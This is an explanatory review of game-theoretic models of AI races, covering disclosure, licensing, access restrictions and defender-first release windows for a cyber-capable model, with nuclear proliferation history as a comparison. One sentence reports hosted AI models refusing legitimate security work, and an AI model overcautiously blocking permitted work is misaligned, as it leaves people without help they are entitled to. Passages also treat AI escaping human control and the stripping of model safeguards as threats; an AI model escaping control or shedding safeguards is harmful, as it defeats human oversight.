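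Gan also finds that openness can slow a race to the pace that is best for the companies as a group. If all three companies published their capability findings immediately, they would work from the same knowledge, and a company that did more research would gain no lead because it would speed up its rivals as much as itself. The extra danger and the time saved would also fall on everyone in the same proportion, so each company would weigh them as if all three were deciding together.

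Gan notes that real publication falls short of this because companies publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. Late publication is a bigger problem near completion, since a three-month delay hardly matters in a five-year race but could decide a four-month one. The result also requires every company to publish, so it does not show that a leader would slow the race by publishing alone. The danger in this model is that AI escapes human control, and the model does not include criminals who might read the findings. Commey's model covers which outsiders a restriction would delay.

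In Gan's model, when one company holds back, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what each company would have without it, and speed up if the prize is small. With three companies, the threshold is a prize three times what each would otherwise have, which is the ratio Gan uses. At that ratio, a little restraint by one company doesn't change the others' speed, and a lot of restraint slows them only partly.

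Openness could also slow a leader by making its next model less profitable. The forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* assumes that customers pay a closed company only for the advantage its model has over the best free one. Suppose customers value the free model at 10 a month, the company's current model at 12 and a possible upgrade at 15. Over a year the company earns 24 without the upgrade and 60 with it, so upgrading is worth 36. If a free model worth 13 appears halfway through the year, the company earns 12 without the upgrade and 42 with it, so upgrading is worth only 30. The free release gives the company less reason to upgrade, but it also gives everyone else a better model to start from.

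### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer to share its knowledge with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the race. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when such a bargain would hold without anyone to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with nuclear energy under a treaty in which most of them agree not to acquire nuclear weapons.

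The players are two states, one of which is ahead. In each period, both decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery could produce *transformative AI*, which ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the other side. Earlier discoveries are useful too, especially to a state that has them alone. In the basic version, each state sees everything the other does.

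Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard gets useful knowledge without paying for research, the leader is sure to finish first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

How wide the gap must be depends on how valuable the earlier discoveries are. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are worth more, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and the bargain may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one case that Stafford and Trager calculate, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to stay out, and if it is three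 or more ahead, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would rather stop sharing and race. If the earlier discoveries are worth too much, the bargain fails whatever the gap.

Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to keep. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing to a quarter of its earlier value, the bargain failed at every gap between leader and laggard. The laggard was willing to stay out even when it was close behind, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to share.

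Withholding everything to widen a lead may therefore backfire. If the laggard gives up, the leader gets what it wanted without sharing. But if the laggard values the earlier discoveries enough to keep going, the wider gap removes the leader's reason to make a deal, and both sides race.

Sharing knowledge with a laggard can keep it from racing when cash payments would fail. If the leader pays the laggard to do nothing, each discovery widens the gap until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. Anticipating this, the laggard would start racing shortly before then, and the leader, anticipating that, would stop paying earlier still. When discoveries come quickly and predictably, the same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so the two sides never make the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing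 reason to keep its promise.

Stafford and Trager mention hosted access as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. It would probably have the same weakness as cash. A country that uses a rival's model over the internet learns little about building its own, so the provider can cut it off later with little to fear. Open weights or published methods would teach the laggard enough to remain a threat, but that knowledge would also make it easier for the laggard to cheat.

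### Why the bargain is hardest to keep near completion

Suppose a laggard has a 10% chance of winning a prize of 100, and racing would cost it 6. Its expected gain from racing is 10 − 6 = 4, so if the leader offers it knowledge worth 5 to stay out, it should accept.

But the knowledge may also help the laggard finish. If it doubles the laggard's chance from 10% to 20%, racing becomes worth 20 − 6 = 14. The laggard already has the knowledge, so it does best to break its promise and race.

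The leader can try to prevent this by promising more knowledge later. Three more instalments worth 5 each would total 15, enough to keep the laggard out, but only if they do not again raise its chance of winning. Monitoring helps if the leader can spot a research programme before handing over what the laggard needs. The leader could also share knowledge that is useful for other things but does not help with the final step. This is hard in computer security, where GLM 5.3 has written exploits by working backwards from published fixes.

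All of this gets harder as the capability nears completion. Receiving one discovery does little for a laggard that needs ten more, but it halves the number left for a laggard that needs two. Stafford and Trager's bargain avoids this problem by having the leader share old discoveries only as it makes new ones, so the laggard never gets closer to the leader. But a leader with only the final step left has no other discoveries to make, so anything it shares narrows the gap.

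The promise of future knowledge is also worth less when transformative AI is close. If each discovery has a 10% chance of producing it, the arrangement lasts for ten discoveries on average. At 50%, it lasts for two. Stafford and Trager list a low chance as one of the conditions for a bargain when the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. A low chance also makes monitoring less important. They find that the bargain can hold even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, as long as transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or severe. The laggard then prefers free knowledge to long and risky research of its own.

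In another version of the model, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. The leader can then promise to hand over one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. This works in some cases, but if the leader makes no discoveries for long enough, it runs out of knowledge to share. The arrangement can then end because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

### Opening, licensing and hiding unfinished work

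In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) ask when a developer would publish its model purely to improve its place in a race. They assume each team knows every team's position and what everyone would gain from a release. A team that publishes its model benefits from outsiders' improvements and a better reputation, but its rivals can use the model too. Each team cares only about its position relative to its best rival, so it publishes if it would gain more than that rival.

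Suppose the leader is at 100, the runner-up at 95 and a third team at 60. If the third team opens its model, it gains 5 and the leader gains 1, so the third team has a reason to publish because it narrows the gap. If the leader opens its model, it gains 3 and the runner-up gains 8, leaving the two tied, so the leader keeps its model closed. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that, in general, teams far behind have the most reason to publish. That fits Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights and OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on their own models, though law and national policy could also explain the difference.

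The same example shows why a developer's self-interest is a poor guide to safety. Suppose that only the third team could use the leader's model, and that doing so would gain it 20. The third team would still be behind the runner-up, so the leader would be willing to help it, however careless it was. Mladenovic and colleagues do not include disasters in their game, and they measure social benefit by total scientific progress. Their results can therefore help predict which developers will publish nearly complete capabilities, but cannot settle whether they should.

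A developer with an unfinished discovery can also keep it secret or license it to a rival for a fee. For example, two companies might each need two discoveries to finish, and each make discoveries at an average rate of one a year. The first company has made one discovery and the second none. If the first keeps its discovery secret, the second has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, and the average wait until one of them finishes is nine months. If the first licenses its discovery, the second has an even chance, and the average wait falls to six months.

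With a prize of 100, the licence reduces the first company's expected winnings by 25, so it will want a fee of at least that much. The second company gains 25, plus whatever it saves by not repeating the work. If it saves 10, any fee between 25 and 35 leaves both companies better off. A licence can therefore benefit both companies while bringing completion forward and doubling the less advanced company's chance of finishing first. A patent would let the first company publish its discovery and still stop its rival from using it, but it would not stop criminals or hostile governments from following the published method.

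Secrecy also affects what rivals believe. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work on contests in which a demonstration attracts more competition, and in which players who learn they are far behind drop out. Hiding progress can also undermine agreements. Gan summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

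### When rivals distrust a warning

A leader that finds evidence of danger might share it and keep the technology to itself. But its rivals may suspect that it is exaggerating, because it would benefit if they stopped work. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines this problem with two labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

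Both labs fear losing their place in the race, so they wait for too much evidence before acting. As a result, even a convincing warning fails to produce a joint response. If one lab shows only its most alarming evidence, it can make the problem worse, because the other lab learns to trust that evidence less.

The more a rival suspects the leader of giving false warnings, the less a warning should raise its estimate of the danger. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a capability is dangerous. It expects the leader to warn whenever the capability is dangerous, but also half the time when it is safe. After a warning, the rival should raise its estimate only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%. If it expected warnings about safe capabilities only 5% of the time, the same warning should raise its estimate to 69%.

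According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This is a problem for a developer that restricts access, because outsiders cannot check its warnings without testing the model. Letting a rival's experts examine the model under supervision would help, but they might learn how to build it.

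An accident might not slow the race, even though it would be harder to dismiss than a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a limited disaster in a race where the loser gets almost nothing. The disaster may persuade everyone that the risk is higher, but each player still has the same reason to finish first. In some cases it speeds up the race. It helps only if it is bad enough to change the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

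### Races played as games

All these results depend on players who calculate well and care only about the listed payoffs. Experiments with real people can show whether they behave as the models predict. Economists have studied research races experimentally for years, and Mladenovic and colleagues suggest that an analysis by Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) could help them add uncertainty to their model.

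*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a more recent game, designed by Domingos and Han, that is specifically about an AI race. In the basic version, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last.

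Within a round, a company earns more from unsafe development whatever the other company does. The risk comes at the end, when a company that has often been unsafe may fail a random draw and lose everything it has earned, including the prize. The maximum risk was set at one of three levels. The language models followed more extreme strategies than people, whose play was more varied. This is a reason to be cautious about models in which all players in the same position behave identically. But the companies in this game choose only between speed and care. They have no technology to share or withhold, and an accident hurts only the company that causes it, so the game cannot be used to test the bargains or the effects of disclosure.

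Simulation games give players more freedom but researchers less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common events across all the games. Players often stole in secret, and their victims sometimes discovered near the end that they had lost an advantage they had spent the whole game building. The formal models mostly leave out theft and let the leader decide how much its rivals receive. A leader that expects theft to succeed has less to gain by withholding. It also has less to offer a laggard, because the laggard could steal the knowledge without promising anything in return.

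## Models of whom a restriction delays

Actors can get an adequate substitute through theft or other means, and some groups get one sooner than others. Commey therefore gives each group its own substitution rate. A restriction then delays the slow groups but has little effect on the fast ones. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers.

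### Three groups and four policies

In Commey's model, a laboratory has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as hostile states, can find substitutes and remove safeguards. *Opportunistic adversaries* misuse the model only when it is easy to get, so the harm they do depends on the laboratory's policy. *Defenders* are the many organisations that protect computer systems. The laboratory chooses one of four policies.

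| Policy | Sophisticated adversaries | Opportunistic adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Must find a substitute | Almost entirely shut out | Mostly have to find a substitute |
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded open weights | Must find a substitute until the window closes | Almost entirely shut out until the window closes | A selected group gets the model at once |
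| Safeguarded open weights | Get the model at once and remove the safeguards | Get the model, but the safeguards deter many | Get the model at once, but the safeguards sometimes obstruct them |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Get the model at once | Get the model at once | Get the model at once |

Safeguards can be worth having even though an expert can remove them. In Commey's illustrative settings, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defence.

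### How much access each group keeps

If a group's substitution rate is *λ* per year, the chance that it has a substitute by time *t* is 1 − exp(−*λt*). Commey gives later access less weight, multiplying access at time *t* by exp(−*ρt*), where *ρ* is the discount rate. Adding up the weighted access over all future time gives

1/*ρ* − 1/(*λ* + *ρ*) = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

A group that has the model from the start gets 1/*ρ*, and 1/(*λ* + *ρ*) is what it loses by having to wait.

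Commey sets the discount rate at 0.35, so a group with the model from the start gets 2.86 discounted years of access. Sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months respectively. Under controlled access, the adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years and the defenders about 1.90. The adversaries lose 0.77 discounted years and the defenders lose 0.95, so the restriction gives the adversaries an advantage they would not have if everyone got the model at once. They gain this advantage at any discount rate, as long as they find substitutes faster than the defenders do.

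These rates are assumptions, but there are reasons defenders might be slower. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a country whose adversaries attack with frontier models while its own defenders lack them because of price, a lack of infrastructure or another state's export decision. An open model does not always solve the problem. The Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download its Kimi K3 model but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which a small hospital will not have. Hosted models can also refuse legitimate work, as the model-sharing company Hugging Face found while investigating a break-in in July 2026.

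The effect of releasing a model also depends on how useful it is to each group. If its usefulness to a group is *q*, release raises that group's expected capability at time *t* by *q* exp(−*λt*), because release matters only if the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. Commey sets direct usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With these values, release adds more to adversaries' capability for the first seven months and more to defenders' after that. When defenders find substitutes faster, release mainly helps adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, the rates are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and the model is equally useful to both. After a year, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders'.

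### When release does better than control

Commey ranks the policies by adding up the benefits of using the model and subtracting the harm from both kinds of adversary and any irreversible loss. In the simple version, the harm that sophisticated adversaries do is proportional to their discounted access. Release gives them the model at once, so the rate at which they find substitutes doesn't affect the harm they do. Under a policy of control, they do more harm the faster they find a substitute. There may therefore be a substitution rate above which release is the better policy.

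Suppose sophisticated adversaries would do 10 units of harm if they had the model from the start. Suppose also that the other effects of release (better defence and wider use, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss) come to a net benefit of 4. If the adversaries could never find a substitute, release would be worse than control by 6 units. Dividing this by the 10 units of harm gives a share, *θ*, of 0.6. The threshold is

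*λ** = *ρθ* / (1 − *θ*),

or 0.35 × 0.6 / 0.4, which is 0.525 a year. Release is better if the adversaries' average wait for a substitute is less than about 23 months.

Adding a loss of 5 units from opportunistic misuse turns the other effects of release into a net loss of 1. Control is then better even if the sophisticated adversaries already have an equivalent model, so there is no longer a threshold. An irreversible loss of 5 units would have the same effect, for example if people kept misusing weights that the laboratory could not recall. If the other effects of release were instead worth more than 10, release would be better even if the adversaries could never find a substitute.

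The claim that determined actors will get the capability anyway is therefore not enough to justify releasing it. It shows that restrictions do little to stop sophisticated adversaries, but they may still be worthwhile because of the others they keep out.

### Giving defenders a head start

A *defender-first window* is a period in which selected defenders have a capability before its developer releases it widely. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes early access for "keystone defenders", mature organisations with an outsized role in digital security. Early access protects people only if these defenders use the capability before adversaries find a substitute or the window closes.

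Commey works out the chance of this from the rate at which the selected defenders deploy a defence, *μ*, the adversaries' substitution rate, *λ*, and the length of the window in years, *τ*. The chance per unit of time that the defenders deploy at time *t* is *μ* exp(−*μt*), and the chance that the adversaries still lack a substitute is exp(−*λt*). Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives

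*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The fraction is the defenders' chance of being first if the window never closed, and the rest of the formula lowers that chance to account for the window closing.

| Deployment and substitution rates | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's main settings (*μ* = 2.5, *λ* = 0.95) | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| Defenders deploy twice as fast (*μ* = 5, *λ* = 0.95) | 65% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
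| Slow defenders and fast adversaries (*μ* = 0.5, *λ* = 4) | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Extending a six-month window to a year raises the chance from 60% to 70%, but doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 80%. If defenders are slow and adversaries are fast, a longer window hardly helps. Commey therefore recommends linking the window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that defenders can sometimes change a system's configuration or block network traffic while they wait for a patch, which would also speed up deployment.

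*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the window in more detail. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each side attempts one step a week, and better AI models raise the chance of success. A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average.

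The table adds up the average times for a single flaw, using Landolt and colleagues' success rates and leaving out the attacker's route through the patch.

| Who has which model | Time until defenders ship a patch | Time until attackers have an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only defenders have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

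Giving the newer model to both attackers and defenders speeds up both but doubles the attackers' lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to defenders puts them a week and a half ahead. In the full model, giving defenders early access makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing Mythos Preview to everyone at once.

Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best window for Mythos Preview would last 24 weeks if there were two flaws to fix, and 12 if there were one. These lengths are rough at best, because a panel of AI personas estimated the success rates from benchmark results, and Landolt and colleagues set the penalty for delay at a level that makes a limited window the best policy. They also assume that attackers stay one model behind until the window closes. At Commey's main rate, there is a 65% chance that adversaries would still lack a substitute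 after 24 weeks, but at a rate of 4 a year, the chance falls to 16%.

### Which policy comes out best

In a fuller comparison of the four policies, Commey assumes that harm rises more steeply the further attackers pull ahead of defenders. In the main settings, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and minimally restricted release last. Commey allows windows of up to two years and warns against treating a result so close to that limit as a recommendation.

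Commey then varied 13 of the model's inputs, including the substitution rates and the amount of opportunistic misuse, across 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best | Where it tends to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, and many defenders who make good use of the model |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | More misuse, but wide access still valuable for defence |
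| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe misuse, and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

The level of opportunistic misuse affects whether controlled access is best much more than how fast adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations where misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% where it is in the highest. It is best in 25.3% of combinations where adversaries' speed is in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% where it is in the fastest.

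The combinations are spread evenly over ranges that Commey chose and did not estimate from data, so a policy's share, such as the 43.6% for safeguarded release, is not the probability that it is the right policy. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widened them. Some of the wins are also very small. The defender-first window was best in 642 combinations, but its margin was practically zero in 118 of them.

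Applying the model to a real release requires measuring how long sophisticated adversaries and defenders each take to find an adequate substitute. The lag between two AI models' release dates is a poor estimate of these times, because an actor may need much longer to put an AI model to use. Nobody has measured the harm caused by attackers who act only when an AI model is easy to get, either.

As in Mladenovic and colleagues' race, a laboratory's self-interest is a poor guide to whether it should control access to a model or publish the weights. Controlled access protects the laboratory's subscription revenue whether or not it delays any adversary, and publishing the weights can undercut a competitor while other people suffer the misuse.

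### Induced effort and unfinished capabilities

Commey's model omits two things that matter when a capability is nearly complete. First, excluded actors choose how much effort to put into finding a substitute, but a stricter restriction does not make them try harder, an effect Commey leaves to future work. Second, the laboratory already has the capability, so nobody has to complete it.

Restriction would be less useful if it induced adversaries to try harder. If being excluded led them to raise their substitution rate from 0.95 to 1.4, their discounted access under control would rise from 2.09 to 2.29 years, and the defenders' chance of deploying within a one-year window would fall from 70% to 63%. But when the capability is finished, extra effort can at worst cancel the delay that restriction causes, so control would never give adversaries more access than the 2.86 years they would get from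 release.

When the capability is unfinished, restricting access can prompt work that completes it sooner, as in the example with two developers. An actor that builds its own bug-finding model after losing access then has the staff and equipment to go on to the final step.

If induced effort is small, Commey's model is easy to extend with a final step that an excluded actor can start once it has a substitute. At a substitution rate of 0.95, the restriction adds an average of 13 months to the actor's wait, whether the final step takes a month or ten years. If the final step takes six months on average, the restriction cuts the chance of finishing within a year from 86% to 39%. The chance of finishing within three years falls less, from almost 100% to 89%.

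### Capabilities spread as training gets cheaper

Toner's point that AI gets cheaper also makes a constant substitution rate unrealistic. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to cheaper computing power and better algorithms. They write a model's performance as

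*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the amount of money spent on training, *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time.

This lowers the cost of reaching any given level of performance, so more actors can reach it (the *access effect*). It also raises the performance achievable on any given budget, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the *performance effect*).

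Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and the cost halves every year. A company with $10 million to spend could train one after 3.3 years, and a small group with $1 million after 6.6 years. By the time the company can train its model, a developer that still spends $100 million can train one that would cost $1 billion today. The large developer reaches each new capability first, but the others eventually reach the older ones without theft or help.

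A leader that withholds its model does not stop the access effect, but can slow it by keeping its algorithms secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published how it designed and trained GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing about how it did so for GPT-4 in 2023. Leaders also widen the gap between themselves and other developers by spending more. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

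The gap can narrow again if there is a *performance ceiling*, a point beyond which better performance adds little in practice, because the leader then gains little from further progress while everyone else catches up. Some dangerous abilities may have such a ceiling. For example, an attacker whose exploits already work every time gains little from a better model.

A leader that stays ahead may be able to use its better model for defence, for example by finding flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about defence in biology, as are Hendrycks and colleagues.

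Pilz and colleagues' *critical period* is much like Toner's adaptation buffer, except that it starts only when someone discovers the dangerous capability. Publishing the model's weights ends the period at once. Withholding them prolongs it only for a time, because the access effect would gradually bring the capability within reach of more actors even if every leading developer paused. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a voluntary pause to work only while few actors could build such a model.

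### When the follower learns from the leader

A pause by the leader may also slow everyone behind it, if they depend on its discoveries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower's monthly progress is

own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is *diffusion*, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. In Gan's main case, *δ* is 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month. The follower can keep learning from a leader that has stopped, but it learns less each month as the gap shrinks.

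Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead and gains 5 points a month. The follower gains 1 point a month from its own research and 4 from diffusion, so it stays 30 points, or six months, behind. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes. After six months the follower is still 9 points behind and gaining only about 2 points a month. It catches up after twelve months, twice its original lag.

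If the leader slows to 3 points a month instead of stopping, the gap shrinks until it reaches 15 points. At that distance the follower gains 2 points a month from diffusion and 1 from its own research, so it also advances by 3. As long as the leader moves faster than the follower could alone, slowing the leader eventually slows the follower by the same amount. Slowing down is therefore safer than it would be if the follower's speed were fixed. But because the gap is smaller, the follower would catch up in about eight months instead of twelve if the leader later had to stop completely.

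How much a real follower depends on the leader is uncertain. Gan's calibration implies that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion. This figure follows mainly from two judgements by the AI Futures Project: that the follower is about six months behind, and that it would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and did not need diffusion would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. Computing power keeps growing during a pause. If both countries paused for a year and the follower then secretly resumed, it would catch up in 8.6 months.

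The timing of restraint also matters. In Gan's main case, racing at full speed carries an 80% chance of a global catastrophe. If the leader pauses for a year at the start to do safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If the leader instead follows a rule that caps its monthly risk, the chance rises to 97%, even though the rule would make the leader safer if it had no rival. The rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower nearly catches up and becomes a second source of danger. A leader that holds back only at the final step could cause the same problem.

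The benefit of an early pause depends heavily on whether the leader, after finishing, can end the danger from the follower's programme. The 29% figure applies only if it can. Otherwise, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

Unlike a pause, secrecy reduces diffusion without slowing the leader. Gan finds that a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a stopped leader, or 14.9 months if diffusion were halved. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as restrictions on computer chips might do, would lengthen the 12 months to 13.5.

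Like Commey, Gan leaves out induced effort, since the follower's research programme does not respond to what the leader does. In the 30-point example, if the leader stopped, halving diffusion would lengthen the time the follower needed to catch up from 12 months to 16. If losing access led the follower to increase its own research by about 60%, the time would return to 12 months, cancelling the gain from secrecy.

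## What the history of nuclear weapons shows

Nuclear history offers evidence about whether restricting access to a dangerous technology leads countries to develop it themselves, because many countries lost access to nuclear technology or never got it. The United States began withholding atomic secrets from its allies in 1946, and historians know a good deal about what the excluded countries did next.

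A nuclear bomb needs a design and enough *fissile material*, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The material is usually harder to get. A country can enrich uranium (raise the share of the rare form that splits easily), or it can make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel (reprocessing). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium enough for a basic bomb, according to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009).

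Enrichment and reprocessing are also used to make reactor fuel, so a country can have a near-complete weapons capability without planning a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes the two technologies as a chokepoint on the way to a bomb and says the United States has tried to keep them even from its closest partners. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the leading nuclear suppliers to stop selling the technologies to any country that did not already have them, but the suppliers could not agree.

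### Countries that lost access

Britain was close to having a nuclear bomb when the United States passed the McMahon Act in August 1946, which stopped Americans from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, and from 1943 some of them worked on the American project. They came home knowing a lot about how the bomb worked, but Britain had no plant to make plutonium. A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952.

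Britain laid the groundwork for the decision before the act became law, so the order of the two doesn't show that the act caused the decision. In August 1945 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, wrote that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. Ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium that December, eight months before the act became law. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, traced the decision largely to a feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon.

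Being excluded probably strengthened that feeling. In October 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued for an expensive enrichment plant partly because he resented how his American counterpart had just spoken to him. The act also ruled out a joint programme, so ministers had to choose between building a bomb alone and having none.

Britain took five years and nine months to go from deciding to build an atomic bomb to testing one. The United States had taken about three years with far more money and people, so American advice could probably have saved Britain a few years at most. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share weapon designs again. By then, withholding the designs did little to stop hydrogen bombs from spreading, because Britain could already make its own.

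The separate programme also had a serious accident. In October 1957 one of the two reactors that made Britain's plutonium, at Windscale in north-west England, caught fire and released radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. The operators had been using modified fuel to make an ingredient for hydrogen bombs. Emery-Xu and colleagues include this kind of danger in their model when they allow the loser's tests to cause accidents.

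The Soviet Union started further behind than Britain, and Western secrecy itself gave it a clue that a bomb was being developed. Early in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov searched Western journals for recent work on splitting uranium and found that the leading researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The letter may not have made much difference, because Soviet spies had learned of Britain's findings in 1941. Stalin approved a small research effort, but he did not make the bomb an urgent priority until after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945.

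Espionage then shortened the work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. It tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design in 1951, so the stolen design probably saved about two years. Uranium was also scarce in the Soviet Union in 1945, and espionage could not supply it. Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, and the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, thought this had saved another year. Two months before the 1949 test, the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953.

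China lost its outside help partway through its bomb program. Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union provided key parts for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, and trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig says it did so partly because it feared an American attack on China. In June 1959 the Soviet Union went back on a promise to supply a sample bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers. China's leaders named their first bomb 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested it in 1964. They had decided to build a bomb in 1955, so the refusal did not prompt the program. The refusal also came too late to do more than slow them down, because they already had parts of the plants and people trained to run them.

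Pakistan was blocked from one route to a bomb and took another. Its leaders decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India. France agreed to supply a reprocessing plant but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan was already working on enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a consortium of British, Dutch and West German enrichment companies. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and the names of companies that sold the parts.

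Pakistan needed more than designs to get a working plant. Kroenig notes that centrifuges turn at roughly the speed of sound and that inexperienced engineers often struggle to stop them from crashing. In the early 1980s China provided enrichment technology, and its technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. China also supplied highly enriched uranium and a bomb design. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first bomb to 1990, about 15 years after Khan's theft, though other accounts put it several years earlier. Western suppliers had tried to keep nuclear technology from Pakistan, but between 1987 and 2002 Pakistan and Khan passed it on to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

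Iraq spent many billions of dollars trying to build a nuclear bomb and never made one. Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, and over the next ten years Iraq tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods before it settled on electromagnets.

Egypt is a less clear case. It asked the Soviet Union and then China for help in the 1960s, and both refused. Kroenig contrasts it with Israel, which had only a small research reactor in 1958. France then built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, and gave it a bomb design. Israel had its first bomb by 1967. The refusals may explain why Egypt has none, but Kroenig also lists French help with reprocessing for Egypt from 1980, and Egypt still did not build a bomb.

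Britain, China and Pakistan all wanted a bomb before anyone withdrew help. Losing it may have made them more determined, and certainly left them with more work to do themselves, but it did not start any of the three programmes. The Soviet Union was never given access, and it would have seen the American programme as a threat even if journals had kept publishing fission research.

### Statistical studies of nuclear help

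The best-known case histories are of countries that succeeded in building nuclear weapons, so they may understate how well refusing help worked. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by comparing all countries over several decades.

Kroenig studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted help as *sensitive* if a government gave another country significant amounts of weapons-grade material, helped it design or build a bomb, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Of the twelve countries that received such help, three (25%) had acquired a bomb by 2000: China, Israel and Pakistan. Six of the other 144 countries (4%) had also acquired one. North Korea, another recipient, tested its first bomb in 2006.

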